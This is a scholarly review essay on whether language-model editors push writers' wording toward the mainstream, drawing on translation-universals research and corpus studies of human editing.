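# Do language model editors normalize writers toward the statistical mainstream?

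## What would it mean for an editor to normalize a writer?

An editor normalizes a writer when its changes move the text toward what is usual in some reference body of language, such as the web, a newspaper archive or the letters of one family. Many people now ask language models to correct, polish or rewrite their drafts, and a common worry is that this routinely normalizes their writing, removing unusual words and regional phrases along with the mistakes. Anyone testing whether it does has to name the reference first, because a change that brings a sentence closer to one body of language can take it further from another.

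An invented sentence shows the difficulty:

> The car needs washed, so we can't go gallivanting untill Sunday.

"Untill" is a spelling mistake. "Needs washed" is a dialect form; most speakers of English would say "needs washing" or "needs to be washed". "Gallivanting" is in every dictionary, but readers notice it. Three editors might send the sentence back like this:

- Correction: The car needs washed, so we can't go gallivanting until Sunday.
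- Word swap: The car needs washed, so we can't go out until Sunday.
- Formal version: As the vehicle requires washing, we will be unable to undertake any excursions until Sunday.

### Marked choices, idiolect and register

A marked choice is a word or construction that stands out because a more expected alternative was available. For example, a writer might choose "go gallivanting" over "go out". The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary defines *gallivant* as going from place to place enjoying yourself, and labels it informal, old-fashioned or humorous. Replacing "go gallivanting" with "go out" therefore loses all of the tone and a little of the meaning, since someone can go out to only one place or not enjoy it.

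Marked and rare are different properties. "Endoplasmic" appears only 115 times in the billion-word Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), according to wordfrequency.info's *Word frequency data*, but it isn't a marked choice in a cell biology paper, where there is no plainer word for the thing. In "needs washed", both words are common but the combination is marked, at least outside the places where people say it, so you couldn't identify it from a list of word frequencies.

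Linguists sort this kind of variation by its source. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a dialect by the social background of the people who produce the language and a register by the situation in which they produce it. "Needs washed" is a matter of dialect, while "can't" is a matter of register, since the same person might write "cannot" in a letter to a court. The narrowest dialect is an idiolect, the language habits of one person. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses "style" to mean much the same thing, following the linguists Crystal and Davy, who described it as the habits and occasional idiosyncrasies that make an individual's language unique.

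An idiolect consists of habits, so one sentence cannot establish it. "Gallivanting" is part of a writer's idiolect if they use it every week, but using it once, for a joke, is only a marked choice. Much of an idiolect is unremarkable, such as how often someone contracts "cannot", how long their sentences run and where they put commas. An editor could flatten all of these habits without changing any word that a reader would have noticed.

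The remaining category is the error, and a workable test for it is whether the writer would withdraw the form once someone pointed it out. Most writers would withdraw "untill", but "needs washed" is harder to classify. When a reader from Pittsburgh asked whether "The clothes need washed" was incorrect, *The Chicago Manual of Style*'s Usage and Grammar page called it "apparently a kind of regionalism" and pointed to a university project on grammatical diversity. Duncan (2025), in *Placing the "Needs Washed" Construction in a Broader Settler Colonial Context*, calls it a well-attested minority feature of British and American English, which Scots-Irish migrants probably brought to the United States in the colonial period. Duncan's survey also found that sizable minorities of Australians, Canadians and New Zealanders accept it. An editor who "fixes" the phrase removes a trace of where the writer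 comes from, and may believe they have only corrected the grammar.

### Correcting, copyediting and rewriting

Correcting, in the narrow sense, means only repairing errors. Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* describes copyediting more broadly, as editing for correctness, accuracy, consistency and completeness, including grammar, spelling, punctuation and usage. "Usage" can be interpreted broadly, and the same definition allows a copy editor to localize a text for a national readership. So a copy editor at a national magazine could change "needs washed" to "needs washing" and be doing the job properly.

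The word swap goes beyond that. Editors Canada classes changes to language level, tone and authorial voice as stylistic editing, though it concedes that people often use "copy editing" loosely to include stylistic editing. Rewriting goes further, because the editor creates new material from content that the writer supplied. The formal version of the car sentence falls somewhere on the border between stylistic editing and rewriting. It keeps the facts, but the only words left from the original are "the", "we", "until" and "Sunday".

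The client's request determines which of these an editor may do. Under Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards*, editors should stay within the scope of the project and the stage of editing, and work toward a consistent voice, tone and register without altering the intended meaning. If the client requests a different level of edit from the one the text requires, the standards advise negotiating before starting work. By this standard, the formal version is a serious fault if the writer wanted a spelling check before texting a cousin, but roughly right if a rental firm wanted a notice for its customers.

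Normalization is therefore not a fault in itself. Changing "untill" to "until" normalizes the writer's spelling, and the writer wants that. The complaint against model editors must be about normalization the writer did not ask for. This is hard to judge when the request is something like "make this better", because it doesn't specify what the editor may change, and the writer and the model usually don't discuss it.

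### Four meanings of "the mainstream"

In the most literal sense, mainstream words are the ones people use most often. Corpora make it possible to count them, but the counts depend heavily on which texts the compilers include. COCA samples eight genres, and in the figures wordfrequency.info publishes for it, "describe" and "guess" are almost equally common, with 159,521 and 159,454 occurrences. But "describe" occurs 49,650 times in academic prose and 4,270 times in television and film, while "guess" occurs 1,552 times in academic prose and 57,719 times in television and film. An editor who systematically replaced words typical of one genre with equally common words typical of another could change the whole sound of a text without changing its average word frequency. *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, a page on English-Corpora.org, gives a similar warning about "seldom". Learners of English may think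 the word is common because their textbooks use it often, but it is much more common in formal genres than in informal ones, and its use in American English is falling sharply.

In this sense, the word swap clearly normalizes the car sentence, while the formal version does the opposite by replacing "go" and "need" with "undertake" and "requires". "Go" and "need" are both among the hundred most frequent words in iWeb, a corpus of 14 billion words from web pages.

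Another meaning is wording to which a language model assigns high probability. That probability depends on the preceding words. "Reticulum" is a very rare word, but after "endoplasmic" it is close to certain. The probability also depends on the model. Grieve and colleagues argue that every language model is a model of whatever variety of language its training texts represent, even if nobody has described that variety or the texts represent it badly. For a model trained on the letters of a Pittsburgh family, "washed" would not be improbable after "needs".

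It is hard to say without a calculation how predictable the formal version would be. Its individual words are rarer, but "we will be unable to" is a stock phrase, and each word makes the next easier to predict. So a text can become more predictable even as its vocabulary becomes less common.

"Mainstream" can also refer to the register of edited formal prose, as used in reports, official letters and most published nonfiction. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, uses "normalization" in roughly this sense, to mean a pull toward a polished register that is less tied to a particular speaker and moment. One convenient sign of it is the loss of contractions. Van Nuenen points out that "I can't stop crying" and "I cannot stop crying" mean the same thing, but the second is more formal and less immediate. The formal version of the car sentence is much closer to this register than the original,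 while the word swap is hardly closer at all, because "we can't go out" is as casual as what it replaced.

Finally, the average could be that of the writers whose work is being edited, which depends on who is in the group. Suppose fifty cousins all write the way the car sentence is written, and an editor gives each of them the formal version. Every text moves away from the group's original average. Now suppose the sentence comes from one clerk in an insurance office where the other forty-nine write like the formal version. The same edit moves the clerk's text toward the group's average. Because the edit is identical in both cases, studying single texts cannot distinguish them.

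### How a language model produces an edit

A human copy editor working in pencil leaves most of the page unmarked, and those words stay as they were. A language model usually writes the whole text out again, including the words it keeps.

The model reads and writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. Its input is the instruction followed by the draft. From these it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible first token of the reply. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the input and runs the calculation again for the next token, and so on until the reply is complete. If I is the instruction, D the draft and t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on the tokens of the edited text, then the probability of the whole edit is

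P(edit | I, D) = P(t₁ | I, D) × P(t₂ | I, D, t₁) × P(t₃ | I, D, t₁, t₂) × …

This process produces every word of the edited text, including the words that do not change. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) describes this as wasteful. In three test collections, one of short text edits and two of bug fixes in computer code, between 74% and 98% of the tokens in the correct output could be copied from the input in whole lines. The process mostly wastes time and money, but the paper notes that it also lets the model change tokens that the edit should have left fixed.

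"Gallivanting" stays in the car sentence only if the model generates it after "so we can't go". The word is a very strong candidate because it is in the draft, models copy well, and most edits keep most words. But it competes with all the continuations that were common in the training texts, such as "out". An instruction to "fix the spelling" should favor the copy, while "polish this" makes the alternatives more likely.

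Small chances of drift add up over a long text. If a draft has 500 tokens that should stay the same, and the model reproduces each one with an independent probability of 99.9%, the chance that it reproduces all 500 is about 61%. At 99.99%, the chance is about 95%. These figures are only an illustration, and real slips are not independent, because one changed word often forces a change in the next. But they show why a model that copies each word almost perfectly can still return a page with a few changes that nobody requested.

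In some systems, the model outputs only the passage to be changed and its replacement, and ordinary software makes the substitution, so the whole text isn't regenerated. Liu proposes having the model name the lines to keep, so that the software can insert them verbatim. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) announced a writing interface for which the company had trained its model GPT-4o to make targeted edits when the user selected a passage, and otherwise to favor rewriting the document. Full regeneration is still common enough that OpenAI offers developers a way to speed it up. Its documentation for *Predicted Outputs* recommends the feature for regenerating a text or code file with minor modifications, where much of the output is known in advance.

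The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of existing text. In post-training, they adjust it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that people, or other models standing in for people, rate highly. What is "probable" for the editing model therefore no longer simply reflects its pretraining texts. Grieve and colleagues observed in 2024 that the dialogue ChatGPT produced was much less diverse and more artificial than everyday English conversation. Whether a model pulls writers toward conventional wording is a separate question from whether training on human preferences adds to that pull.

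### The simple hypothesis and its rivals

The simplest account of model editing is that models replace rare words with frequent ones. This has some intuitive appeal, since language models work with probabilities. If it is correct, the words a model removes should on the whole be rarer in a specified corpus than the words that replace them.

One rival account is that models move texts toward a single register, that of edited formal prose. This account predicts the formal version, and it can contradict the simple hypothesis because formal prose contains many uncommon words. If the draft is a chatty message made up entirely of common words, the simple hypothesis predicts little change in vocabulary, whereas the register account predicts that the model will add rarer, more formal words. If the draft is a stiff official letter, the model should remove uncommon words under the simple hypothesis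 but keep most of them under the register account.

The other rival is convergence, a fall in the differences between texts by different writers. It describes a group of texts, and it can occur or fail to occur whichever way the individual texts move. Suppose three writers use 10, 20 and 30 contractions per thousand words. An editor who removes eight from each leaves them at 2, 12 and 22, which is a shift toward formality without convergence. If the editor instead brings all three to 20, the differences disappear but the average stays the same, and the most formal writer becomes more casual. Bringing all three down to 2 would produce both the shift and convergence.

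## What has research on translation found about the loss of unusual wording?

Translators, like editors, produce a new text from somebody else's, and scholars have asked since at least 1980 how much of a writer's unusual wording survives translation. Their work suggests some hypotheses about model editors and some reasons those hypotheses are hard to test.

Not everyone has seen the loss of unusual wording as a fault. In 1540 the French translator Étienne Dolet advised translators to avoid unusual words and expressions. In 1993 the novelist Milan Kundera complained that his translators violated his metaphors, cut his repetitions and tried to enrich his simple vocabulary. Chesterman, in *Hypotheses about translation universals*, places both men in a long tradition of general claims about what translations do or should do. Kundera's complaint about vocabulary describes the opposite of the simple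 hypothesis that editors replace rare words with frequent ones, since his translators apparently found his words too plain.

### Baker's universals and Toury's laws

In the 1990s researchers began to test such claims on large electronic collections of text. Mona Baker, a translation scholar in Manchester, proposed that they look for translation universals, meaning features that mark translated texts whatever the languages involved. Her method was to compare translations into a language with texts first written in that language. Oster (2022), in *Normalization*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the four universals Baker named:

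- Explicitation: translators spell out what the source left implicit. One sign is the optional "that", as in "she said that he had left", which Baker expected to find more often in translated English.
- Simplification: translators use easier language, for instance shorter sentences.
- Normalization, or conservatism: translators keep to the typical patterns of the target language and even exaggerate them. They might replace an author's odd punctuation with the conventional kind.
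- Levelling out: translated texts vary less than texts first written in the same language. Baker's suggested signs were a less varied vocabulary and a lower share of content words, such as nouns and verbs.

Baker defines normalization relative to untranslated writing in the target language, and translators can overshoot that standard. Hebrew writers, for example, often use binomials, set pairs of words like the English "safe and sound". Kenny (1998) recounts in *Creatures of Habit?* that the Israeli scholar Gideon Toury observed translators into Hebrew using them even more than Hebrew authors did.

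Baker (1998), in *Réexplorer la langue de la traduction*, reported early results from a corpus of novels, biographies, newspaper articles and airline magazines translated into English. The translations used the most frequent English words considerably more often than texts first written in English did, and their vocabulary was less varied. They were also strikingly similar to one another on every feature she examined, while the untranslated texts differed more. Convergence among edited texts would look much like this. But a few of the translations differed greatly from the rest, and Baker warned that the corpus, at about three million words, was too small to support strong hypotheses.

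Under the law of growing standardization, one of two laws Toury proposed, translators replace structures in the source with ones that suit the target language, whether its grammar requires the change or convention merely favors it. A likely example comes from a study of about fifty Dutch novels in English translation, in which Ria Vanderauwera noticed that the translators were reluctant to reproduce unusual imagery and word choice.

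Under the law of interference, features of the source text carry over into the translation. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats a classic Swedish example. A translator may translate "a silly thing happened" word for word as *en fånig sak hände*, although Swedes would more naturally say *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened".

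The two laws describe opposite tendencies, but a translator can follow both in one sentence by replacing the author's metaphor with a more common phrase and copying grammar that is ordinary in the source language but unusual in the target language. The translation is then less unusual than the original in its imagery and more unusual in its grammar.

The Finnish scholar Sonja Tirkkonen-Condit added the hypothesis that translators underuse "unique items", which are words and constructions in the target language that have no straightforward counterpart in the source language. Finnish, for example, has single verbs for having enough time to do something (*ehtiä*) and for having enough energy to do it (*jaksaa*). Nothing in an English sentence prompts a translator to think of these verbs, and a more literal version is usually acceptable, so under this hypothesis they should be rarer in translated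 Finnish than in texts originally written in Finnish.

English phrasal verbs, such as "cool down" and "run away", may be a similar case. Oster describes a 2017 study in which Bert Cappelle and Rudy Loock found fewer of them in fiction translated from Romance languages than in fiction translated from Germanic languages or originally written in English. Romance languages make less use of such structures. The finding counts against normalization in Baker's sense, because phrasal verbs are typical of English and a normalizing translator should use too many of them. A reader is unlikely to notice the loss, because no individual sentence is wrong.

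### What Kenny found about creative words

Dorothy Kenny, of Dublin City University, studied how translators handle wording that is unusual in the source language. Her 1998 article concentrates on collocations, which she defines as words that occur close together, whether habitually or only once. The researcher checks a collocation from the source text in a large reference corpus of the source language, then checks the translator's version in a reference corpus of the target language. The corpus needs to be large because a researcher can't tell much about how unusual a pair of words is from one occurrence in a 30,000-word extract of a novel, but a pair missing from 100 million words probably is unusual.

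One of Kenny's examples is "a brief three-cornered glance", from a novel by Lesley Glaister. In a corpus of about fifty million words of English, Kenny found sidelong, cursory and furtive glances, but no three-cornered ones. The German translator, Hans-Christian Oeser, invented a compound for it, *Dreiecksblick*, or "triangular glance". His editor wanted a conventional phrase about looking stealthily or fleetingly out of the corner of one's eye. Oeser got his way, but the disagreement shows that the wording of a published translation isn't always the translator's choice.

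Kenny also suggested that translators "sanitize" texts by choosing more neutral vocabulary than the author did. In her example, from Gerry Conlon's autobiography, Conlon recalls cashing his uncle's "giro", a British welfare check, and losing the money on a dog race. The word isn't an insult, but in the corpus it appeared near "scroungers", "handout" and "meths". Linguists use the term "semantic prosody" for the associations a word picks up from the words that usually appear near it. In the German version, Conlon steals a checkbook and writes a large check, so the uncle is no longer poor and the theft is less shabby. Kenny conceded that the translators seem to have misunderstood "giro", which makes the example weak evidence of a tendency to tone things down. She presented sanitization as a hypothesis and said her examples were not representative of translation from English into German.

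In *Lexis and creativity in translation*, Kenny (2001) studied a two-million-word parallel corpus she had built from German literary texts and their English translations. She used word frequency lists to find words that occurred only once (hapax legomena) and picked out those that looked creative. She also searched for creative collocations with the common word *Auge* ("eye"). The translators had normalized around 44% of the creative one-off words but only 16% of the creative collocations with *Auge*.

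That leaves about 56% of the words and 84% of the collocations that the translators did not normalize. They kept at most these shares, since a translator can also drop an expression. Normalization was the less common outcome in both groups, but it was much more common for words than for collocations. One possible reason is that German writers can coin compounds freely and English often has no single word to match, whereas a strange pairing of two ordinary words can be translated more or less word for word.

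Translators can also keep very conspicuous oddities. Gerhard Roth wrote *Die Autobiographie des Albert Einstein* with non-standard spellings and without capital letters, which German requires for every noun. Kenny reports in *Lonely words* that Roth's translator, Malcolm Green, reproduced both. Perhaps Green had little choice, because the spelling was so obviously deliberate.

Prinzl (2016), in *Death to Neologisms*, found much heavier losses in eleven English versions of Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice*, published between 1924 and 2012. She used her intuition as a native speaker to list words that Mann seemed to have invented, then checked them twice against corpora. The translators nearly always normalized these coinages, and when they did preserve one, the English was usually less inventive. Prinzl found the same treatment in early and late translations, although some scholars expect later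 translations of a book to stay closer to the original.

Prinzl's result and Kenny's 44% are hard to compare because Prinzl studied a single novella and Kenny a collection of books, and each had to judge what counted as creative. Some of the loss must also come from differences between the languages, since a compound that Mann could form easily in German may be clumsy in English. Those differences can't explain why an editor removes an invented word from a draft already written in English.

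### Two comparisons that can disagree

Kenny compared translations with their source texts, while Baker compared them with texts originally written in the same language. Chesterman used this difference to distinguish two kinds of universal. S-universals are claims about how translations differ from, or resemble, their sources. He includes Kenny's sanitization, the normalization of dialect and the reduction of repetition here. T-universals are claims about how translations differ from comparable texts originally written in the same language, and he includes simplification and the underuse of unique items among them.

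Whether a translator seems to have normalized a text can depend on what the translation is compared with. Suppose a German novel has 20 unusual phrases per thousand sentences, its English translation has 12, and novels first written in English average 8. A researcher with only the source would find that the translation had lost two-fifths of the unusual phrases, and would report that the translator normalized the text. A researcher with only the English novels would find that the translation was more unusual than average, and wouldn't report normalization.

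Researchers can also see flattening where there was none. If the German novel had only 5 unusual phrases per thousand sentences and the translator kept all of them, the English version would still look conventional next to other English novels. Baker found that the translated texts relied more on common words, but this doesn't establish whether the translators introduced them or the original authors already wrote that way.

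Whether a result counts as normalization can also depend on the choice of comparison texts. Oster describes a 2011 study in which Silvia Bernardini and Adriano Ferraresi examined computing manuals that volunteers had translated from English into Italian. The translations contained fewer English borrowings than manuals first written in Italian, and the researchers interpreted this as normalization. It is, compared with Italian in general. But Italian programmers evidently use a lot of English in their manuals, so compared with them, the volunteers had moved away from the usual wording.

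### Do universals exist?

Juliane House, a German linguist, has argued that there are no universals of translation as such. She attributes whatever is universal in translated texts to language use in general, and the rest to the language pair, the direction of translation and the genre. In 2010, Viktor Becher objected more narrowly to the idea that translators spell things out because of something inherent in translating. He argued that scholars should first look for ordinary causes, such as differences between the grammars and habits of the two languages. For instance, if German writers link their sentences more explicitly than English writers do, a translator into German will add connecting words just to produce normal German.

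Several of the studies that Oster reviews support the general objection. Špela Vintar and Silvia Hansen-Schirra counted cognates, which are words with similar forms in both languages, such as "system" and German *System*. Translations into German contained more cognates than texts originally written in German, a sign of interference. Translations into Slovene contained slightly fewer than texts originally written in Slovene, a sign of normalization. Isabelle Delaere and Gert De Sutter found that the result can also vary with register, for example between administrative and journalistic texts. Baker herself expected translators to normalize less when the source text and its language had high status, which is odd if normalization is universal.

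Nobody can study all translations, and Chesterman points out that many supposedly universal claims seem to fit only literary or Bible translation. Scholars also use "standardization", "normalization", "simplification" and "levelling" for overlapping ideas and measure them in different ways. For example, Chesterman lists lower lexical variety as a form of simplification, whereas Baker offered it as a sign of levelling out. He also lists both conventionalization and untypical lexical patterning as possible T-universals, though the same feature of a text could hardly show both.

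Chesterman replies that researchers can never confirm a universal, but that the patterns they find are still worth knowing, including those that hold only for certain kinds of text or translator. Bernardini and Kenny (2020), in *Corpora*, note that many scholars now prefer to speak of "typical features" of translation. This seems right, and it makes the research more useful for thinking about model editors. Even if not every model normalizes every draft, it would be enough to know which models do so, and with which texts and requests.

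Some researchers have asked whether these patterns are specific to translation. They group it with other kinds of "constrained communication", such as editing and writing in a foreign language. *Comparing collocations in translated and learner language* examines texts by Italian learners of English. The word pairs in their translations were more strongly associated, meaning more typical as pairs, than those in their English essays. Both tasks involved writing in a foreign language, so working from a source text may itself push people toward conventional phrasing. However, the two sets of texts differed in size and structure because the researchers had to use what was available.

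Scholars also disagree about why translators would normalize. Baker thought translators knew that readers and critics would judge a translation by different standards than an original, and unconsciously chose the safest structures to meet those expectations. If James Joyce had presented *Ulysses* as a translation, she observed, readers would surely have received it differently. Anthony Pym similarly explains normalization as a way of avoiding risk when several renderings are possible and there isn't time to check them all. Sandra Halverson's "gravitational pull" hypothesis attributes it to memory, because the most typical expressions in the target language come to mind most readily. The first two explanations depend on the translator worrying about how the work will be received. Halverson's has a closer parallel in a language model, which assigns higher probability to some continuations than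 to others.

### Machine translation that people corrected

Translation agencies were already asking people to correct machine output, known as post-editing, before large language models. Earlier studies had mostly counted errors, and by that standard post-edited texts were as good as human translations or better. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, asked whether post-edited texts differed from human translations in style. He used three existing datasets covering five translation directions. Each dataset contained human translations made from scratch, raw machine translations and post-edited ones.

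He measured lexical diversity with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The figures below show how much lower this ratio was in the post-edited and raw machine texts than in the human translations.

| Texts | Direction | Post-edited | Raw machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (Taraxü) | German to English | −2.1% | −2.9% |
| News (Taraxü) | English to German | −1.8% | −3.6% |
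| News (Taraxü) | Spanish to German | −1.3% | −5.9% |
| Subtitles (IWSLT) | English to German | −3.9% | −10.9% |
| Subtitles (IWSLT) | English to French | −1.2% | −6.0% |
| News (Microsoft) | Chinese to English | −4.8% | −7.0% |

The raw machine output had the least varied vocabulary every time, and post-editors restored only part of the missing variety. Toral's explanation is that machine translation systems tend to produce the renderings most frequent in their training data, and that the draft then influences the person correcting it. In the subtitles, the neural systems produced less varied vocabulary than the older statistical ones, although their output needed less correction.

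Post-edited texts also had a lower share of content words than human translations in all six comparisons. Their part-of-speech sequences, such as adjective followed by noun, were closer to the source language, which Toral interpreted as interference.

He concluded that post-edited texts are simpler and more normalized than human translations, but the evidence for "more normalized" is thin because it rests on sentence length. In five of the six comparisons, the post-edited sentences were closer in length to the source sentences than the human translations were. The exception was the English-to-French subtitles, where the human translations were closer. Similar length is mainly a sign of interference from the source text, and it doesn't show that anyone replaced unusual wording with usual wording. The vocabulary result is sounder, but it measures how varied the words were, and a text with little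 variety can still use rare words.

Toral acknowledged weaknesses in the datasets. Volunteers, not necessarily professionals, translated the subtitles, while professionals did the post-editing. The Taraxü news articles were originally in Czech, and the human translators worked from the Czech, whereas the machines worked from translations of the articles. Only the Chinese news avoids both problems. Even there, the post-editors started from Google Translate's output, while the raw machine texts came from a better system, so the post-edited texts in the last row of the table aren't corrections of the raw machine texts.

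### Translations by language models

Language models translate less literally than those older systems did. In a 2025 study that Kunz and colleagues summarize, Kong and Macken found that language models used a more varied vocabulary than specialized translation systems, but that a classifier could still tell their translations from human ones almost perfectly.

Kunz and colleagues built a set of 600 English subtitle sentences, each translated into Swedish by OPUS-MT, a small specialized system, by OpenAI's GPT-5 and by a human annotator. The type-token ratio was 33.0% for OPUS-MT, 34.8% for GPT-5 and 35.0% for the human. A second annotator judged GPT-5's version to be as acceptable as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in another 6%. These figures probably make the machines look worse than they are in general, because the first annotator chose sentences that OPUS-MT had translated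 awkwardly and then wrote more idiomatic alternatives.

One example shows the difference between interference and normalization. Someone says of a house, "It's got good bones." OPUS-MT, the older system, translated this literally, with the Swedish word for bones or legs, and lost the meaning. GPT-5 wrote *Den har bra grundförutsättningar*, "it has good basic prerequisites", which gets the sense roughly right but loses the image. The human annotator chose *Den har bra stomme*, "it has good framing", which is idiomatic for a house. GPT-5's version is the kind of change the normalization hypothesis predicts, but it's a single example. Elsewhere GPT-5 was as literal as OPUS-MT. Both used the ordinary Swedish word for clean to translate "We could make you look clean", an offer from police to a suspect.

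The researchers also tested sixteen smaller models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on pairs of Swedish sentences, one translated by OPUS-MT and one by the human. They checked which sentence each model assigned the higher probability per token. Given only the Swedish, the models gave the human sentence the higher probability in 46% to 58% of pairs. When the prompt included the English original and asked for a translation, the figure fell for every model, to between 32% and 49%, so including the source shifted the models toward literal phrasing. Adding some of the preceding dialogue raised the figure again, and with five earlier sentences the best model went from 49% to 57%. The test did not include large models such as GPT-5, so it provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in the systems that most people use.

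In another 2025 study, Li and colleagues asked annotators to mark unnatural passages in translations by language models. According to Kunz and colleagues, Li's team found many and traced the problem to translated text in the models' training data. Asking for a natural style in the prompt did not reliably help. Li and colleagues instead proposed having the model revise its own translation in a separate step, which is close to asking it to edit.

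### Which hypotheses apply to editing?

Most of the hypotheses can be applied to editing in one language by treating the writer's draft as the source text. Normalization predicts that a model will change "go gallivanting" to "go out" and "needs washed" to "needs washing". Simplification predicts a narrower vocabulary and greater use of common words, and explicitation predicts more connecting words and more optional uses of "that". Levelling out predicts that different writers' texts will become more alike. Sanitization predicts that neutral words will replace those with rough or shabby associations, even when the neutral words are no more common.

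Both of Chesterman's comparisons are also possible for model edits. A researcher can compare the edit with the draft to see what the model changed, or with unedited writing of the same kind to see whether the result is unusually conventional. The first comparison is easier than it was for Kenny, who needed separate reference corpora for German and English and had to judge whether an odd expression in one language was as odd as its counterpart in the other. A draft and its edit are in the same language, so one corpus can serve for both.

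Interference doesn't apply directly to editing, and the unique items hypothesis loses its usual cause, because there is no foreign-language source. The draft still influences the editor, much as a source text influences a translator. But staying close to the draft preserves unusual words like "gallivanting", whereas a translator who stays too close to the source writes odd Swedish.

Foreign phrasing could still enter a model's edits through its training. In the Swedish experiment, even without any English in the prompt, most of the smaller models preferred the awkward machine translation in at least half of the pairs. If such a model polished a Swedish writer's draft, it might replace idiomatic Swedish with phrasing modeled on English. That would normalize the draft toward the model's training texts but move it further from the way Swedes usually write.

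## Do human editors do the same?

Human editors can also favor conventional wording, as did the one who wanted to replace Oeser's "triangular glance." Evidence that models normalize drafts would mean little without knowing roughly how much human editors do it. Linguists have studied editing far less than translation because they need the manuscript as well as the published text. Much of their research on editing began as a test of an idea from translation research.

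### Mediation universals

In 2008 Margherita Ulrych and Amanda Murphy drew on Chesterman's idea of constrained communication to propose replacing translation universals with "mediation universals", features of any text that someone has processed or rewritten for a particular audience. Mediation included editing, post-editing and ghostwriting. If they were right, edited English should show explicitation, simplification and normalization much as translated English does.

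Their evidence came from EuroCom, a corpus of European Commission documents that non-native speakers drafted in English and native speakers then edited. Bisiada recounts in *Universals of editing and translation* (2017) that they found "in order to" and "as well as" more common in EuroCom than in the British National Corpus, which they treated as unmediated English. But both phrases were more common in the drafts than in the edited versions, so the editors had apparently been cutting them. This normalizes the documents relative to the British corpus and doesn't suggest that editing produces such phrases.

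Bisiada objects that the British National Corpus consists mostly of newspapers, periodicals and books, which editors had already worked on. Under Ulrych and Murphy's definition, almost every published text is mediated, except perhaps spontaneous posts and comments. Their hypothesis is hard to disprove because there is so little unmediated text to compare with. Tests that compare a model's edits with published prose face a similar difficulty, because human editors have already worked on that prose.

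### What the Commission's editors changed

In *The editing of non-native texts and translation* (2010), Anselmi looked at the individual revisions in EuroCom. The editors corrected articles, prepositions and false cognates, but they also replaced correct wording with more common wording. One changed "stimulated the further development" to "encouraged further development". In a reference corpus of about 553 million words, Anselmi found "development" as the object of "encourage" 298 times and of "stimulate" 126 times. Another editor replaced "expediting" with "speed up". Editors also sometimes changed "facilitate", "assist" and "contribute to" to "help", and the edited texts contained 101 more uses of "help" than the drafts.

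The simple hypothesis predicts these swaps, but they contradict the register account because they make formal documents less formal. The editors may have made them partly because their reference works included a booklet called *How to write clearly*. Anselmi says the editors systematically replaced Latin and Greek vocabulary, but she doesn't count how often they did this or the reverse. The editors made some sentences more explicit by adding an optional "that" and others less explicit by deleting one.

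The editors also left some very unusual habits in place. Sentences began with "as regards" 102 times per million words in the drafts and 118 times in the edited versions, compared with 0.4 times in the reference corpus. Starting a sentence this way isn't wrong, so an editor working line by line has little reason to notice how often it happens.

### Translated, edited and unedited English

Haidee Kruger, a linguist then at North-West University in South Africa, tested the mediation hypothesis more directly in *A corpus-based study of the mediation effect in translated and edited language* (2012). Kruger used 1.2 million words of academic, instructional, popular and news writing from 1997 to 2010. The three subcorpora were English translations from Afrikaans, professionally edited texts originally written in English, and unedited English texts, which Bisiada says were the manuscripts of the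 edited ones.

Kruger measured explicitation by counting the optional "that", full forms rather than contractions, and linking adverbials such as "however". She measured normalization by counting coinages and loanwords, stock phrases, and inclusive language, and simplification by lexical diversity and average word length. If mediation has effects of its own, the translated and edited texts should resemble each other and differ from the unedited ones.

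Kruger found almost no evidence of this. The translated texts differed consistently from the edited ones on all three supposed universals. She suggested that this was because translators work between two languages and have to produce a new text, whereas editors work on an existing one. She concluded that editing may have a different kind of effect, not that it has none.

Language models usually regenerate the whole draft when they edit. If producing a new text encourages normalization, as she suggests, their edits could resemble translations more than a human editor's do.

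Bisiada saw a weakness in Kruger's corpus. Publishers usually edit translations before printing them, so many of the translated texts had probably been edited too. To separate the effects of translation from those of editing, he needed unedited translations.

### German business articles before and after editing

Bisiada obtained manuscripts from a translation company in Cologne, which had translated articles from the *Harvard Business Review* for its German sister magazine, the *Harvard Business Manager*. He compared 27 of these manuscripts with their published versions and with 27 articles written in German for the same magazine. The corpus totaled about 300,000 words.

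| Feature | Unedited translations | Edited translations | Edited German originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.96 | 16.68 | 15.91 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Clauses with *dass* ("that"), per 10,000 words | 17.48 | 17.41 | 9.29 |
| Common three-word phrases, per 1,000 words | 3.63 | 3.53 | 2.11 |
| One-off words missing from a reference corpus, per 10,000 words | 4.84 | 4.36 | 18.53 |

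Lexical diversity here is the type-token ratio within a moving window of 500 words, averaged over the text. Only for this and sentence length did Bisiada find a statistically significant difference between the unedited and edited translations. In both cases the editors brought the translations closer to the magazine's own German articles. They made the sentences shorter, as simplification predicts, but the vocabulary more varied, which it doesn't. (One sentence in Bisiada's discussion has the editors lowering the type-token ratio. This must be a slip, because his measurements show a rise.)

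The editors hardly changed the stock phrases or the *dass* clauses, which remained much more common in the translations than in the German originals. They may have widened the gap in unusual words. The magazine's own authors coined words such as *Gedankenwerker* ("thought worker") and *Lächelanordnungen* ("orders to smile"), while the translations had few such coinages before editing and slightly fewer afterward. Bisiada suggests that editors allow authors more freedom than translators. That is possible, but he had no manuscripts of the German originals, so we can't tell how many coinages the editors removed from those.

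His statistical test also makes small changes hard to detect. It treats the manuscripts and published translations as separate sets of articles, even though they are the same 27 articles at two stages. The number of unusual words varies so much from article to article that the test could easily miss a small loss in each. The figures therefore don't establish that the editors left unusual words alone.

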